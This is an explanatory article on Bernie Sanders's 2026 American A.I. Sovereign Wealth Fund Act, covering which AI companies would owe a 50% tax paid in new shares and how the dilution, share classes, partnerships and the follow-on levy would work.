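# The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act: what Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill requires and how it would work

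## What is the bill, and where did it come from?

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is a United States Senate bill that would make large artificial intelligence companies issue enough new shares to the federal government for it to own half of each company. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced it on 18 June 2026 as S. 4825 of the 119th Congress (GovInfo, 2026). The shares would go into a public fund under a new seven-member commission, which would vote them and place its own people on company boards. Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments to Americans and on public services. The Senate has not voted on the bill, which will lapse when the 119th Congress's two-year term ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

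### Shares, dilution and a tax paid in stock

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its owner gets a portion of any profit the company pays out (a dividend) and usually a vote on who sits on the board of directors. Many companies have more than one class of share. Founders of technology companies, for instance, often keep shares with ten votes each while outside investors buy shares with one vote each, so an investor can own a large part of the company's value but have little say in running it. The bill would give the government half of the shares in every class.

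When a company issues new shares to someone else, its existing shareholders keep all their shares but own a smaller percentage of the company. This is called dilution. Suppose an investor owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, or 10%. If the company issues 100 new shares to the government, the investor owns 10 of 200 shares, or 5%, and the government owns 50%. A "50% tax" of this kind therefore doubles the number of shares. The company pays no cash, but the existing owners bear the cost because each now owns half as much of the business.

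The transfer is legally an excise tax, which is a tax on a particular product or activity, such as gasoline or tobacco, rather than on income in general. This one would tax what the bill's drafters call "systemically important AI activity". Businesses normally pay excise taxes in money, but a company could pay this one only in newly issued stock.

The stock would then go into a sovereign wealth fund, which Schena (2026) defines as a government-run fund that invests surplus state revenue for long-term savings and economic stability. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, was built with oil money. Sanders's fund would fit the definition only loosely, because the government would have no surplus to invest and would get its stakes by taxing the companies.

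### The law professors' proposal

Peter Coy of the New York Times reported that Sanders proposed a public stake after seeing an article by two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis. They had been presenting the concept at conferences for a couple of years, according to Coy's column, which TaxProf Blog excerpts in *How to Tax AI*. Their paper *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025) proposed a one-time tax, paid in stock, on companies that own generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, music or code.

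Their case begins with four harms: the unauthorized use of millions of copyrighted works to train AI, job losses, algorithmic discrimination, and the concentration of wealth. They argue that copyright lawsuits will compensate few creators, while a tax can return something to the whole public, whose work and data went into the models.

The bill requires stock instead of cash partly because young technology companies often report losses for years, so an income tax would collect little until they had come to dominate their markets. A stake in the company has value from the first day. New shares also dilute the holdings of investors whom American tax law has trouble reaching, such as a Saudi state fund, exactly as they dilute those of a shareholder in Ohio. Stock also carries votes, and an owner can see information inside the company and object to a decision before it does damage, while a regulator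 often acts only afterwards.

Because dilution makes AI a less attractive investment, Bearer-Friend and Polcz expected less money to flow into it. They also thought public owners might delay some kinds of development. They judged these drawbacks smaller than the harms of AI, but they did not measure either, and they called any conclusion about future investment speculative.

The bill borrows much of the professors' proposal. One of their designs had each company hand over stock in the same proportions as the classes it already had outstanding, and the bill adopts that rule in nearly the same words. Another had companies move their AI into a separate entity and pay the tax only in that entity's stock. Sanders combined the two, so a company with other businesses must first split off its AI business, and the tax then applies to the part that holds the AI. The bill also includes versions of three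 other suggestions from the professors: an exemption for companies with low revenue, reports to the tax authorities from large buyers of AI, and a public fund that keeps its shares instead of selling them.

Sanders differed most from Bearer-Friend and Polcz on the size of the stake. They wrote that they "do not envision a controlling interest" for the government. They named no rate, which they regarded as largely a political choice, and they wanted the tax to apply only once because even a low annual rate would eventually give the government control. Sanders set the stake at half and added a second levy. Whenever a company that has already paid the first levy issues more stock, it would owe the government a matching amount, so that later share issues could not dilute the public's half.

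Sanders also widened the range of companies covered. The professors targeted owners of generative AI models and suggested including any supplier, such as a chipmaker, that earned more than a set share of its revenue from those owners. The bill directly covers businesses in AI data centers, AI computing hardware, large AI models and advanced robotics with more than $200 million in annual receipts from that work.

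### From essay to bill

Sanders made the plan public on 1 June 2026 in a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) covered it the same morning. In a Senate speech that day, printed in the Congressional Record as *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), he described a one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock, which he called far more valuable than their profits. He said the plan was meant to give the public a direct role in deciding how A.I. develops and to use the money it makes to improve life for everyone.

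No bill text was available at that point. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* noted that Sanders had not said how large a company must be to owe the tax or who would control the government's shares. That week he met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at Altman's request. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he too wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake.

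The bill Sanders introduced on 18 June filled both gaps, with the $200 million threshold and the seven-member commission. The Senate referred it that day to the Committee on Finance, which handles tax legislation. Sanders's office announced it in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The $7 trillion figure is the office's own estimate.

### The reasons in the findings

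Like many bills, Sanders's opens with findings, which are statements of fact and principle that explain why Congress should act. The bill has ten. Findings impose no duties, though a court may consult them to work out a law's purpose.

The first four make the moral argument that the public should share in the wealth that a public resource generates. On this account, AI is such a resource because its economic value comes from humanity's collective intelligence: the books, songs, journalism, computer code, scientific research, conversations and other work produced over generations. The argument is also that a small number of "oligarchs" have "essentially stolen" that work, without permission or payment, to control most of the value, and that the wealth must therefore benefit humanity.

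The next five findings give precedents. Alaska set up its Permanent Fund from oil revenue 50 years ago and pays residents a yearly dividend. The findings list payments of $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, a fall of more than two thirds. The Texas Permanent School Fund distributed nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–2027 school year. The bill dates it to 1845, but the Texas legislature endowed it in 1854. Six states run such funds today, holding more than $300 billion in total, and 67 countries operate more than 100 funds.

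These examples show that American governments can run public funds for generations, but they give weaker support to the claim that AI belongs in the same category as oil. Alaska owned the land under its largest oil field and collected revenue as the owner. The public's claim to AI has to be established by argument in the findings, and the word "stolen" treats as settled a legal dispute that Bearer-Friend and Polcz described more cautiously as alleged copyright infringement. The argument also fits some covered companies better than others. A developer trains its models on human writing, but a chipmaker, as the two professors observed, does not necessarily own any part of the algorithms that run on its chips. Even if every finding is correct, none of them explains why the figure should be half rather than a tenth or a quarter.

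The tenth finding is that industry leaders support an AI sovereign wealth fund. It cites OpenAI, Anthropic, and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI. OpenAI did propose a public wealth fund, and the finding attributes a similar idea to Anthropic. But the quotation from Musk is about a "universal" high income, paid by federal check, as an answer to unemployment caused by AI. It doesn't mention a fund or public ownership. Altman had already rejected the 50% figure when speaking to Sanders in person. In an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday (2026), Sanders described the position of people like Altman and President Trump as an offer to give back 5% of profits, and said his own plan was very different.

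### The bill's four sections

Nearly all of the bill is in section 3, most of which would amend the Internal Revenue Code, the main body of federal tax law. The bill uses the term "applicable AI company" for a corporation or partnership that meets its tests. A plainer term is "covered company".

| Part of the bill | Contents |
|---|---|
| Section 1 | The short title |
| Section 2 | The ten findings |
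| Section 3(a) | The tax: which companies owe it, how many shares they owe, and in what form |
| Section 3(b) | The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund, and the Independent Commission for Democratic AI that would manage it |
| Section 3(c) | Reports to the tax authorities from large buyers of AI goods and services |
| Section 3(d) and (e) | Penalties for underpaying the tax and for failing to file a return |
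| Section 3(f) | Rules against avoiding the tax by moving a company's legal home abroad |
| Section 3(g) and (h) | Clerical changes, and a start date 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| Section 4 | The split between a covered company's AI business and everything else, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce |

Sanders's office also issued a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, and much of what the public has heard about the bill comes from that summary. The Associated Press based its first report on it. The summary differs from the bill's text in several places. Both the summary and the press release describe a "one-time" tax, although the text contains the second levy on later share issues. According to the summary, the Fund "will distribute 5 percent" of its value each year, but the text only authorizes Congress to appropriate that much, less the cost of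 running the Fund, and a later Congress could appropriate nothing. In his Senate speech, Sanders spoke of equal representation on each company's board, whereas the text calls for as many directors as the government's shares entitle it to elect.

Where the documents disagree, the bill's text governs. Senators vote on the text, and the Treasury, the companies and the courts would have to follow it if it became law. The summary and the press release are the sponsor's descriptions of his bill and have no legal force.

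### Status in December 2026

The public record shows no movement on the bill since the day Sanders introduced it. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) found no cosponsors the following afternoon. In August, the tracking service BillTrack50's page for the bill (2026) still listed a single sponsor, and the last action was the referral to the Finance Committee. There is no public sign of a House version, a committee hearing or an official cost estimate, so nobody in government outside Sanders's office has published a figure for what the tax would raise.

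Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Voters seem more receptive. Schena cites a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. That result is little evidence of whether they support the rest of the bill, such as forcing companies to split up.

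Sanders has since backed a separate major AI bill. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that he and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation in September to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Like the wealth fund bill, it is unlikely to pass.

The more immediate obstacle is time, because the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and every bill that has not passed by then expires. Sanders, whose Senate term runs until 2031, could reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and start over in committee. Each Congress reuses bill numbers. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* page for Senate bill 4686, for example, shows a proposal for a commission on robotics in the present Congress. In the previous Congress, the same number belonged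 to a bill on the disclosure of student loan interest rates, which reached a committee hearing in September 2024 and is now labelled "Introduced - Dead".

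## Which companies would have to hand over shares?

Any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from an AI business would owe the tax. The bill defines an AI business as one "engaged in activities related to" AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Each category has its own tests, but the words "related to" make it hard to know exactly which companies would be covered.

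The definition does not depend on profit. OpenAI would owe the tax even though it spent far more than it took in, according to leaked financial reports cited in R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*. The reports put its operating losses at 237% in 2024 and 160% in 2025.

A company's legal form matters little. The U.S. Code defines a partnership to include joint ventures and other unincorporated organizations, so a company could not avoid the requirement by not incorporating. The bill covers private companies as well as publicly traded ones. A nonprofit university with a large enough data center might also meet the bill's definition, though it would have no stock to hand over.

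### Counting to $200 million

The bill first applies to tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. By default, it measures a company's receipts over the calendar year in which the tax year begins. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its first relevant year began in July 2026, but the bill would count its receipts from January to December 2026. A company may elect to use its own tax year instead, but would then need the Treasury's consent to switch back.

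A company would be covered if its AI receipts exceeded the threshold in a single year. The bill borrows three minor rules from an *Internal Revenue Code* test for smaller businesses, but it leaves out that test's three-year averaging of receipts and the inflation adjustment to its $25 million limit. Under the borrowed rules, a company subtracts refunds for returned goods, includes the receipts of any predecessor, and scales up receipts from a short tax year to a full year. A company with $60 million in AI receipts in a three-month first tax year would therefore count as having $240 million.

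The bill also has no rule for a company whose AI receipts later fall. It covers a company that passes the test for "any taxable year" after 2025, so the plainest reading is that passing once makes a company covered permanently. The company would then owe the government matching shares whenever it issued stock, even if its AI sales had shrunk to almost nothing.

The bill counts related firms together. It uses a grouping rule from a federal tax credit on wages, under which companies generally form one group if a parent owns more than 50% of each. This stops a company from splitting a $300 million AI business among three subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. It also brings in small members of large groups. Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet controls, would pass the receipts test because of Google's AI sales, regardless of its own fare revenue.

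The grouping rule applies only to counting receipts, and the bill doesn't specify which member of a group owes the tax. If a parent and its subsidiary both ran AI businesses and each owed the tax separately, the government would hold half of the parent and half of the subsidiary. The government's total interest in the subsidiary would be 75%, including what it owned through the parent.

### Do receipts from all sources count?

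The bill counts only gross receipts "from such trades or businesses", meaning AI businesses, so a supermarket chain with $100 billion in grocery sales and $50 million in AI sales would owe nothing. The tax reporter Maureen Leddy reads the test the same way in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, and the sponsor's summary refers to "annual AI sales". *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a broader test than the bill's, reporting that the use of gross receipts lets Sanders include money earned "from all sources".

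Gross receipts and revenue are nearly the same, since both record money coming in before costs, but Reason also treated gross receipts as the wider measure. Receipts determine which companies owe the tax, but companies pay it in new shares, which takes no cash out of the business. R Street mistakenly described the tax as a levy on gross receipts that would deprive AI companies of money to reinvest.

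Still, Reason's reading is more accurate for a company whose products all have some AI in them. The bill counts all the receipts of any business engaged in AI-related activities, not just the receipts that AI produced. Suppose a company sells office software with a built-in AI assistant. Every subscription counts if the software and the assistant are one business, but only the assistant's receipts count if they are two. The Treasury would have general authority to write regulations on the tax, but the bill gives it no method for deciding where one business stops and another begins.

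### The four categories

A site can qualify as an **AI data center** through its use or its equipment. The use test covers any site where companies develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The equipment test requires a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, enough for 1,000 server racks drawing 20 kilowatts each. The site must also have either racks that can receive at least 20 kilowatts or a liquid cooling system. Connected sites under common control count as one, so an operator could not stay below 20 megawatts by splitting a campus into smaller buildings.

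These power and cooling requirements describe the sort of building that AI companies use, but a building can meet them without running any AI. A large bitcoin mine that submerges its machines in liquid would qualify, and so would a privately owned supercomputer center that runs only weather simulations.

**AI computing infrastructure.** This category covers semiconductors, and products containing them, "that will be used" in an AI data center or to train or deploy AI models at scale. The bill gives computers, networking equipment and data storage systems as examples. It sets no minimum performance, so the category includes ordinary memory chips as well as the fastest AI processors. Because almost all modern equipment contains a chip, the category could extend to the cooling controllers and security cameras in a data center.

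Whether a product qualifies depends on what the customer will do with it, which a manufacturer selling through distributors may not know. Phones are also hard to classify. A phone that runs an AI model is a product containing chips, and a company that sells 100 million such phones is arguably deploying the model at scale. But "at scale" could also mean one very large installation, in which case no phone would qualify.

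The bill defines **AI services** as developing, distributing or selling an AI model whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning, which would include consulting or any app with a chatbot. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need less than 12 days to do that much work. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number as a sign that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks.

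Each year the Treasury secretary, in coordination with the commerce secretary, would adjust the threshold to account for improvements in training methods. If engineers learned to produce an equally good model with half the computing power, the threshold should fall to about 5 × 10^24 operations. The test would therefore stay at roughly the level of capability that 10^25 operations could achieve when the bill became law. As AI improves, more developers would reach that level, including some well behind the leaders.

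The bill is less clear about which computing counts toward the total. It refers only to the computing power used to train the model, and leaves the Treasury to decide how much to include from failed experiments, further training after the main run, and the use of an older model to generate training data for a new one.

**Advanced robotics** covers researching, producing or manufacturing machines that use AI to perform tasks at least partly independently of direct human control. The machines must be for "commercial or industrial applications", so a robot vacuum cleaner built for hotels counts, but one built for homes probably doesn't. The category has no threshold for computing power or ability, and the bill never defines "artificial intelligence", so even a factory arm that uses simple image recognition to pick parts from a bin might count.

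### How far does "related to" stretch?

A business only has to engage in activities "related to" one of the four categories, so it doesn't have to own a data center or make chips. The bill also widens the meaning of "business" by borrowing a definition from the part of the U.S. Code that limits the tax losses people can claim from businesses they take no real part in. That definition of "trade or business" includes research and, so far as Treasury regulations provide, any activity "in connection with" a business. The bill removes the condition about regulations, so connected activities would count without any action by the Treasury.

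Read literally, the two phrases together would cover a very large number of companies. A construction firm that builds data centers, a utility that supplies their electricity, and a bank that lends the money all engage in activities related to data centers. A law firm organized as a partnership, as many are, would owe the government half of its partnership interests if it earned more than $200 million from data center deals.

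A court would probably not go that far. In a 1995 case about employee benefit plans, the Supreme Court declined to read "relate to" as broadly as possible, because almost anything relates to something else. Judges also try to avoid absurd results, and the bill's term for its target, "systemically important AI activity", hardly fits a law firm. The Treasury could also narrow the definition through regulations, but the bill doesn't require it to publish any before the tax takes effect, so a builder or utility might have to guess whether it was a covered company.

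### Running the test on particular companies

Many of the companies that critics have named are easy to classify. The table uses a company's older sales figures if they are already far above the threshold.

| Company | Grounds for coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Develops and sells access to models above 10^25 operations, with receipts in the billions | Clear |
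| Chipmaker (Nvidia) | Had $115 billion in data center revenue in the year to January 2025 | Clear |
| Server maker (Dell) | Sells computers for AI data centers | Clear |
| Cloud company (Amazon) | Runs AI data centers; its cloud division had sales of about $108 billion in 2024 | Clear, though the size of its AI business is doubtful |
| Data center landlord (Digital Realty) | Had revenue of about $5.6 billion in 2024 | Clear if about 4% of that comes from qualifying sites |
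| Warehouse robot maker (Symbotic) | Sells AI-guided robots; revenue was about $1.8 billion in its 2024 financial year | Clear |
| Carmaker (Tesla) | Develops humanoid robots and robotaxis | Clear for robotics work, doubtful for ordinary cars |
| Software firm reselling another company's model | May "distribute" or "sell" the model | Doubtful |
| Utility or construction firm | Does work "related to" data centers | Doubtful |
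| Foreign chipmaker (TSMC) | Makes AI chips, but under a foreign parent | Doubtful |

Amazon would pass the test if as little as 0.2 percent of its cloud sales came from AI. It is harder to determine how much of the cloud division belongs to the AI business. If a data center passes the power and cooling test, the whole site counts as an AI data center, including the servers that host ordinary websites and payroll systems. That would enlarge the AI business, in which the government would take half the shares after Amazon split off its other businesses.

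The definition covers sites with one occupant or many, so a company that rents space to other firms counts even if it never runs an AI model itself. A smaller landlord might own several qualifying sites and still owe nothing, even if its tenants earn far more from them, because the test depends on the rent it collects.

Whether Tesla would have to hand over shares depends on what the bill means by a commercial application. Robotaxis clearly qualify because they carry paying passengers. Private cars that can steer themselves also use AI to perform a task partly independently of a person, but they may not count as commercial because their owners use them for personal trips. If they don't count, Tesla would need $200 million of AI receipts from elsewhere in its business to be covered, unless the Treasury treated all of its work on cars and robots as one business.

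R Street's list of covered companies also includes IBM, a less obvious case than Nvidia or Dell. IBM develops AI models, but those below 10^25 operations would not count as AI services. Whether the bill covers IBM might instead depend on its sales of computers and storage systems to AI data centers. SpaceX, a rocket company that appears in other lists, is a clearer case because it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026.

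Software resellers are the most difficult case because there are so many of them. For example, a company might have $300 million in annual sales of customer service software that sends each customer's question to a model on Anthropic's computers and displays the answer. The company did not develop the model and never has a copy of it, so it could be seen as only a user, and the bill's definition of AI services does not include use.

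The bill lists "distribution" and "sale" and doesn't require the seller to have made the model. A firm that sells access to Anthropic's model with few changes looks like a distributor. One that uses the model for a single feature in a large accounting program looks more like a user, but the Treasury could still argue that its activities are "related to" AI services. If that argument succeeded, software companies that had never trained a model could owe the tax because they relied on somebody else's, and the 10^25 threshold would do little to protect them.

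### Companies outside the United States

The definition appears to include foreign companies as well as American ones. It covers "any corporation or partnership", and in the tax code "corporation" by itself can mean either a domestic one, organized under American law, or a foreign one, which is any other. The bill's rule on companies that move abroad refers to a "domestic corporation which is an applicable AI company", and "domestic" would be unnecessary there if every covered company were American. The $200 million test also isn't limited to sales in the United States.

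Taken literally, the bill would therefore require TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, to hand over a 50 percent stake. The same would apply to Samsung in South Korea and to Huawei and Alibaba in China.

There are good reasons to doubt that reading. The rule on moving abroad would treat some foreign companies as American so that they couldn't avoid the tax, and the rule would be much less necessary if the tax already applied to foreign companies. American courts also presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The sponsor's summary, though not binding, describes the targets as the largest AI companies "in America".

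The bill would also be hard to enforce against TSMC. Congress can override the charter of an American company, but TSMC issues its shares under Taiwanese law. If TSMC refused to hand over shares, the United States could penalize its operations or seize its property in the United States, but could not create new TSMC shares.

The bill would apply much more easily to the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. TSMC's subsidiary in Arizona is a domestic corporation that makes chips, and the grouping rule would probably add its parent's receipts to its own. The U.S. government could then own half of the Arizona company but none of TSMC's factories in Taiwan. That would give foreign chipmakers a strong reason to build their next factories outside the United States.

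R Street argues that the bill would give China the lead in AI and advanced computing. Much of its case concerns political interference and lost investment, but the treatment of foreign companies is also relevant. If the tax covers only American companies, American developers would give up half their shares and have government representatives on their boards, while their Chinese competitors would not. If it also covers foreign companies, the United States would have little practical means of collecting the shares owed by a company based in China.

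### Only "the largest AI companies"?

Sanders has presented the bill as a measure against a small group. Sanders named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in his New York Times essay, and the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders refers to "the largest" AI companies and "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs". Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* objected that the universe of AI companies is "massive" and that the bill extends to Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, likewise expected the tax to go beyond the industry's leading firms in American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*

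The critics are right about the text, because the definition doesn't rank companies by size or limit how many it covers, and $200 million is a low bar in this industry. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports a projection of close to $600 billion in AI-related investment in the United States in 2026. Spread evenly, that would give close to 3,000 suppliers $200 million each. A few companies receive a disproportionate share of the money, so this is not an estimate of how many would owe the tax, but it shows that a supplier could pass the threshold with a very small share of the market.

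Sanders's own estimate also assumes that the bill covers a broad range of companies. For a 50% stake in the covered businesses to be worth $7 trillion, the businesses must be worth about $14 trillion in total. That is more than 14 times the $965 billion valuation that Newsday reported for Anthropic. The model developers named in the essay could not plausibly account for that much, so chipmakers and cloud companies would have to make up much of the rest.

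The sponsor's phrase better describes where the value lies. The Congressional Research Service found that several large technology companies with significant AI activities, including Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, made up more than 40% of the S&P 500's total market value. A few such companies could provide most of the Fund's wealth even if hundreds of smaller ones also owed shares. Axios also exaggerated when it wrote that the government would get half of "everything from Amazon to Nvidia", because Amazon's shops and warehouses would not go to the government merely because its cloud division was a covered business.

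Most of the money would come from larger companies, but the rate does not rise gradually with size. The bill requires AI receipts to "exceed" $200 million, so a company with exactly that amount owes nothing, while one with a dollar more owes half of its equity. The sponsor's summary puts the threshold at "$200 million or more", which would also include a company with exactly $200 million.

Such a sharp cutoff would give a growing company good reason to stay just below it. A robot maker with $195 million in sales could turn down a large order, or delay it until January, to avoid giving up half the company. An investor considering the company would have to expect that dilution as soon as the business succeeded. Raising the threshold would spare more small companies but move the problem to larger ones, unless Congress also phased in the government's share.

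## How would half of a company's equity reach the government?

A covered company would issue new shares to the Treasury, free of charge, until the government owned half of its shares. After that, whenever the company issued shares to anyone else, it would owe the government an equal number.

### A tax on stock, a transfer or a tax on profits?

News outlets have described the levy in conflicting ways. Moran (2026), in *Sen. Sanders Wants to Take 50% of AI Profits*, called it a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' profits. The Associated Press (2026) described a tax on the companies' stock, which they would pay in shares instead of cash. Axios wrote that the government would "take" 50% stakes, and put the word "tax" in quotation marks. Leddy called it a "remittance tax", which could confuse readers because the term normally means a tax on money sent abroad.

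The tax is on the largest AI companies' stock, not on their profits, as Moran claimed. Sanders had told the Senate this three days before Moran's column appeared, calling the stock "far more valuable" than the profits. The difference matters most for companies that lose money, such as OpenAI, which would owe nothing under a tax on profits. Nvidia, which is very profitable, would pay billions in cash under a profits tax, but its shareholders would still own the whole company.

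The bill's text settles the other differences. It classifies the levy as a federal excise tax (a label that opponents could challenge in court), imposes it on the company rather than its shareholders, and allows payment only in newly issued shares. The word "transfer" fairly describes the result, but it wrongly suggests that existing shares change hands. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) correctly write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that companies would owe half the equity in their AI business, "paid in newly issued shares".

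The ban on using existing shares affects who pays. Without it, a company with 100 shares could buy 50 from willing sellers and give them to the Treasury. The sellers would receive the full price, and the company would spend much of its cash. Issuing new shares keeps that cash in the business and reduces every owner's percentage stake, including the stakes of those who would have liked to sell.

### Why 100 new shares and not 50

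The bill requires the government to hold 50% of the company's outstanding equity immediately after the tax is paid. The company has to work out how many shares that takes. Most taxes are instead calculated by applying a rate to an amount, such as a year's income.

In the earlier example, a company with 100 shares issued 100 more. The American Action Forum pointed out that issuing 50 would give the government only 50 of 150 shares, or one third.

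The same reasoning gives a formula for any target. If a company has N shares and issues x new ones to the government, the government's fraction is x/(N + x). Setting that equal to the target share s and solving for x gives:

x = N × s/(1 − s)

When s is one half, s/(1 − s) equals 1, so the company issues as many new shares as it already has. An existing owner keeps 1 − s of their former percentage, in this case half.

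| Government's target | New shares per 100 existing shares | What remains of a 10% holding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 11.1 | 9% |
| 25% | 33.3 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 100 | 5% |

The first row shows the size of the stake that OpenAI has reportedly considered giving the government voluntarily, according to Polcz and Bearer-Friend. The stake Sanders's bill requires is ten times as large but takes 19 times as many new shares, because each new share also increases the total number of shares.

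The effect on the share price would resemble that of a two-for-one stock split. In a normal split, a company doubles its shares and gives the extra ones to its existing owners, so each share is worth half as much but each owner has twice as many. Under the bill, the government would receive all the extra shares. If a company with 100 shares was worth $100 billion and its total value did not change, each share would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, and an owner's 10 shares would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion.

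Calculating the tax doesn't require valuing the company, which is one practical advantage. The Treasury could count a private developer's shares without deciding whether the business was worth $500 billion or $1 trillion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expected compliance costs to be low, since large firms issue shares routinely.

### Half of every class

The company must issue shares of each class "in exact proportion" to the equity it already has, so it could not create a special non-voting class to satisfy the tax. Suppose it has 80 ordinary shares with one vote each and 20 founders' shares with ten votes each. It would issue the government another 80 ordinary shares and 20 founders' shares, so the government would have half the votes as well as half the value.

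Bearer-Friend and Polcz saw an advantage in copying a company's existing share classes, because private investors with the same kind of stock as the public would share its interest in having the company pay dividends and protect the share price. They also saw a drawback in that the same percentage may bring more control in one company than in another with a different structure. That would be a serious problem for a small stake, since 10% of a company with scattered shareholders carries more influence than 10% of one that its founder controls. It matters less at 50%, because the government's votes would equal everyone else's combined in either company.

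Preferred shares, which start-up investors usually hold, create a less obvious problem. If the company is sold, those investors are typically entitled to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose investors have put $10 billion into preferred shares, founders and employees own the ordinary shares, and a buyer pays a disappointing $15 billion. The investors take $10 billion, and the founders and employees share the remaining $5 billion.

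After the tax, the company would have twice as many preferred shares, with a claim to the first $20 billion. All $15 billion from the sale would therefore go to preferred shareholders, split evenly between the government and the private investors at $7.5 billion each. The loss would fall very unevenly on the private side, since the investors would get a quarter less than before, while the founders and employees would get nothing.

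### Overriding charters and shareholder votes

A corporation's charter limits how many shares it may issue, and raising the limit normally requires a shareholder vote. A company with 100 shares and a limit of 150 could not double its share count without that vote. The bill would require the company to issue the government's shares even if doing so exceeded the limit or its governing documents required director or shareholder approval, so founders who control most of the votes could not block the issuance.

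The bill has no rule on whether issuing shares to the government would trigger investors' anti-dilution rights. Start-up investors often negotiate these rights, which entitle them to extra shares if the company later issues stock at a lower price than they paid. The government would pay nothing for its shares. The bill does override any charter provision that would stop the company from issuing them.

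If issuing shares to the government triggered some investors' anti-dilution rights, the company would owe those investors more shares, and the additional tax would then require it to issue matching shares to the government. The government would keep its half, and founders, employees and other owners without anti-dilution rights would bear the loss.

### Partnerships

Partnerships have no stock, so the bill taxes "any capital or profits interest" instead. A capital interest is a claim on what would remain if the partnership sold everything and paid its debts. A profits interest is a claim on part of its future profits.

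The rights to a partnership's capital and profits can belong to different people. Suppose one partner supplied all the capital and receives 80% of the profits, while another runs the business in return for the other 20%. After the tax, the government would have half the capital and half the profits. The investor would keep half the capital and 40% of the profits, and the manager would keep 10% of the profits.

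This part of the bill could apply to many limited liability companies, because one with two or more owners counts as a partnership for federal tax purposes unless it chooses otherwise. Bearer-Friend and Polcz noted that such a company would have to specify how it divides profits and losses with the government, whereas a share of stock already has a fixed claim. Some partnership agreements give one partner the early profits and another the later ones, or divide losses differently from gains. The bill has no method for taking half of such an arrangement, so the Treasury would have to write one.

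The government might also take on liabilities. In many partnerships, at least one general partner is responsible for debts that the business cannot pay. If the government took every type of interest in exact proportion, it could become a general partner too. The Treasury would probably try to prevent that through regulation, perhaps by having the government take an interest with the same claim on profits but no responsibility for debts.

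### Is it really a one-time tax?

A covered company pays the initial tax once, but the additional tax applies every time it issues equity after that. The sponsor's summary, the Associated Press and Roll Call all describe the tax as one-time, which is accurate only for the initial tax.

The rate is one for one. If a company sells 10 new shares to an investor, it must issue another 10 to the government. The investor keeps all 10, and the government gets half of the 20 shares issued in total. Axios wrote that a company would have to "cede 50% of that additional equity", which could be misread as giving the government five of the investor's 10 shares. The government's own shares do not count as a new issue. Otherwise, 10 matching shares would require 10 more, and the process would never end.

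For example, a company worth $100 billion that has already paid the initial tax might have 200 shares worth $500 million each, with the government owning half of them. If the company then raises $10 billion from new investors, its value rises to $110 billion. The investors need one eleventh of the company, or about 9%, to get what they paid for.

| Owner | Before | After, with the additional tax | After, without the additional tax |
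|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 100 shares (50%) | 122.2 shares (50%) | 100 shares (45.5%) |
| Earlier private owners | 100 shares (50%) | 100 shares (40.9%) | 100 shares (45.5%) |
| New investors | None | 22.2 shares (9.1%) | 20 shares (9.1%) |

Without the additional tax, the company would sell 20 shares at $500 million each. The government and the earlier private owners would each fall to about 45.5%, but neither would lose money, because each stake would still be worth $50 billion of the company's $110 billion. With the additional tax, the company would also have to give the government a free share for each one it sold. The price would drop to $450 million, and the company would have to sell about 22 shares to raise the same amount.

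The government's half is then worth $55 billion, up from $50 billion, although it has invested nothing. The earlier private owners' holding falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. Each dollar the company raises therefore moves 50 cents of value from these owners to the government. New investors who understand the rule would pay less for their shares and lose nothing.

These losses add up for a company that raises money often. If it raised 10% of its value five times, the original private owners' stake would fall from 50% to about 18%. Without the additional tax, they would keep about 31%, but the government's stake would also fall to about 31%, which the tax is meant to prevent.

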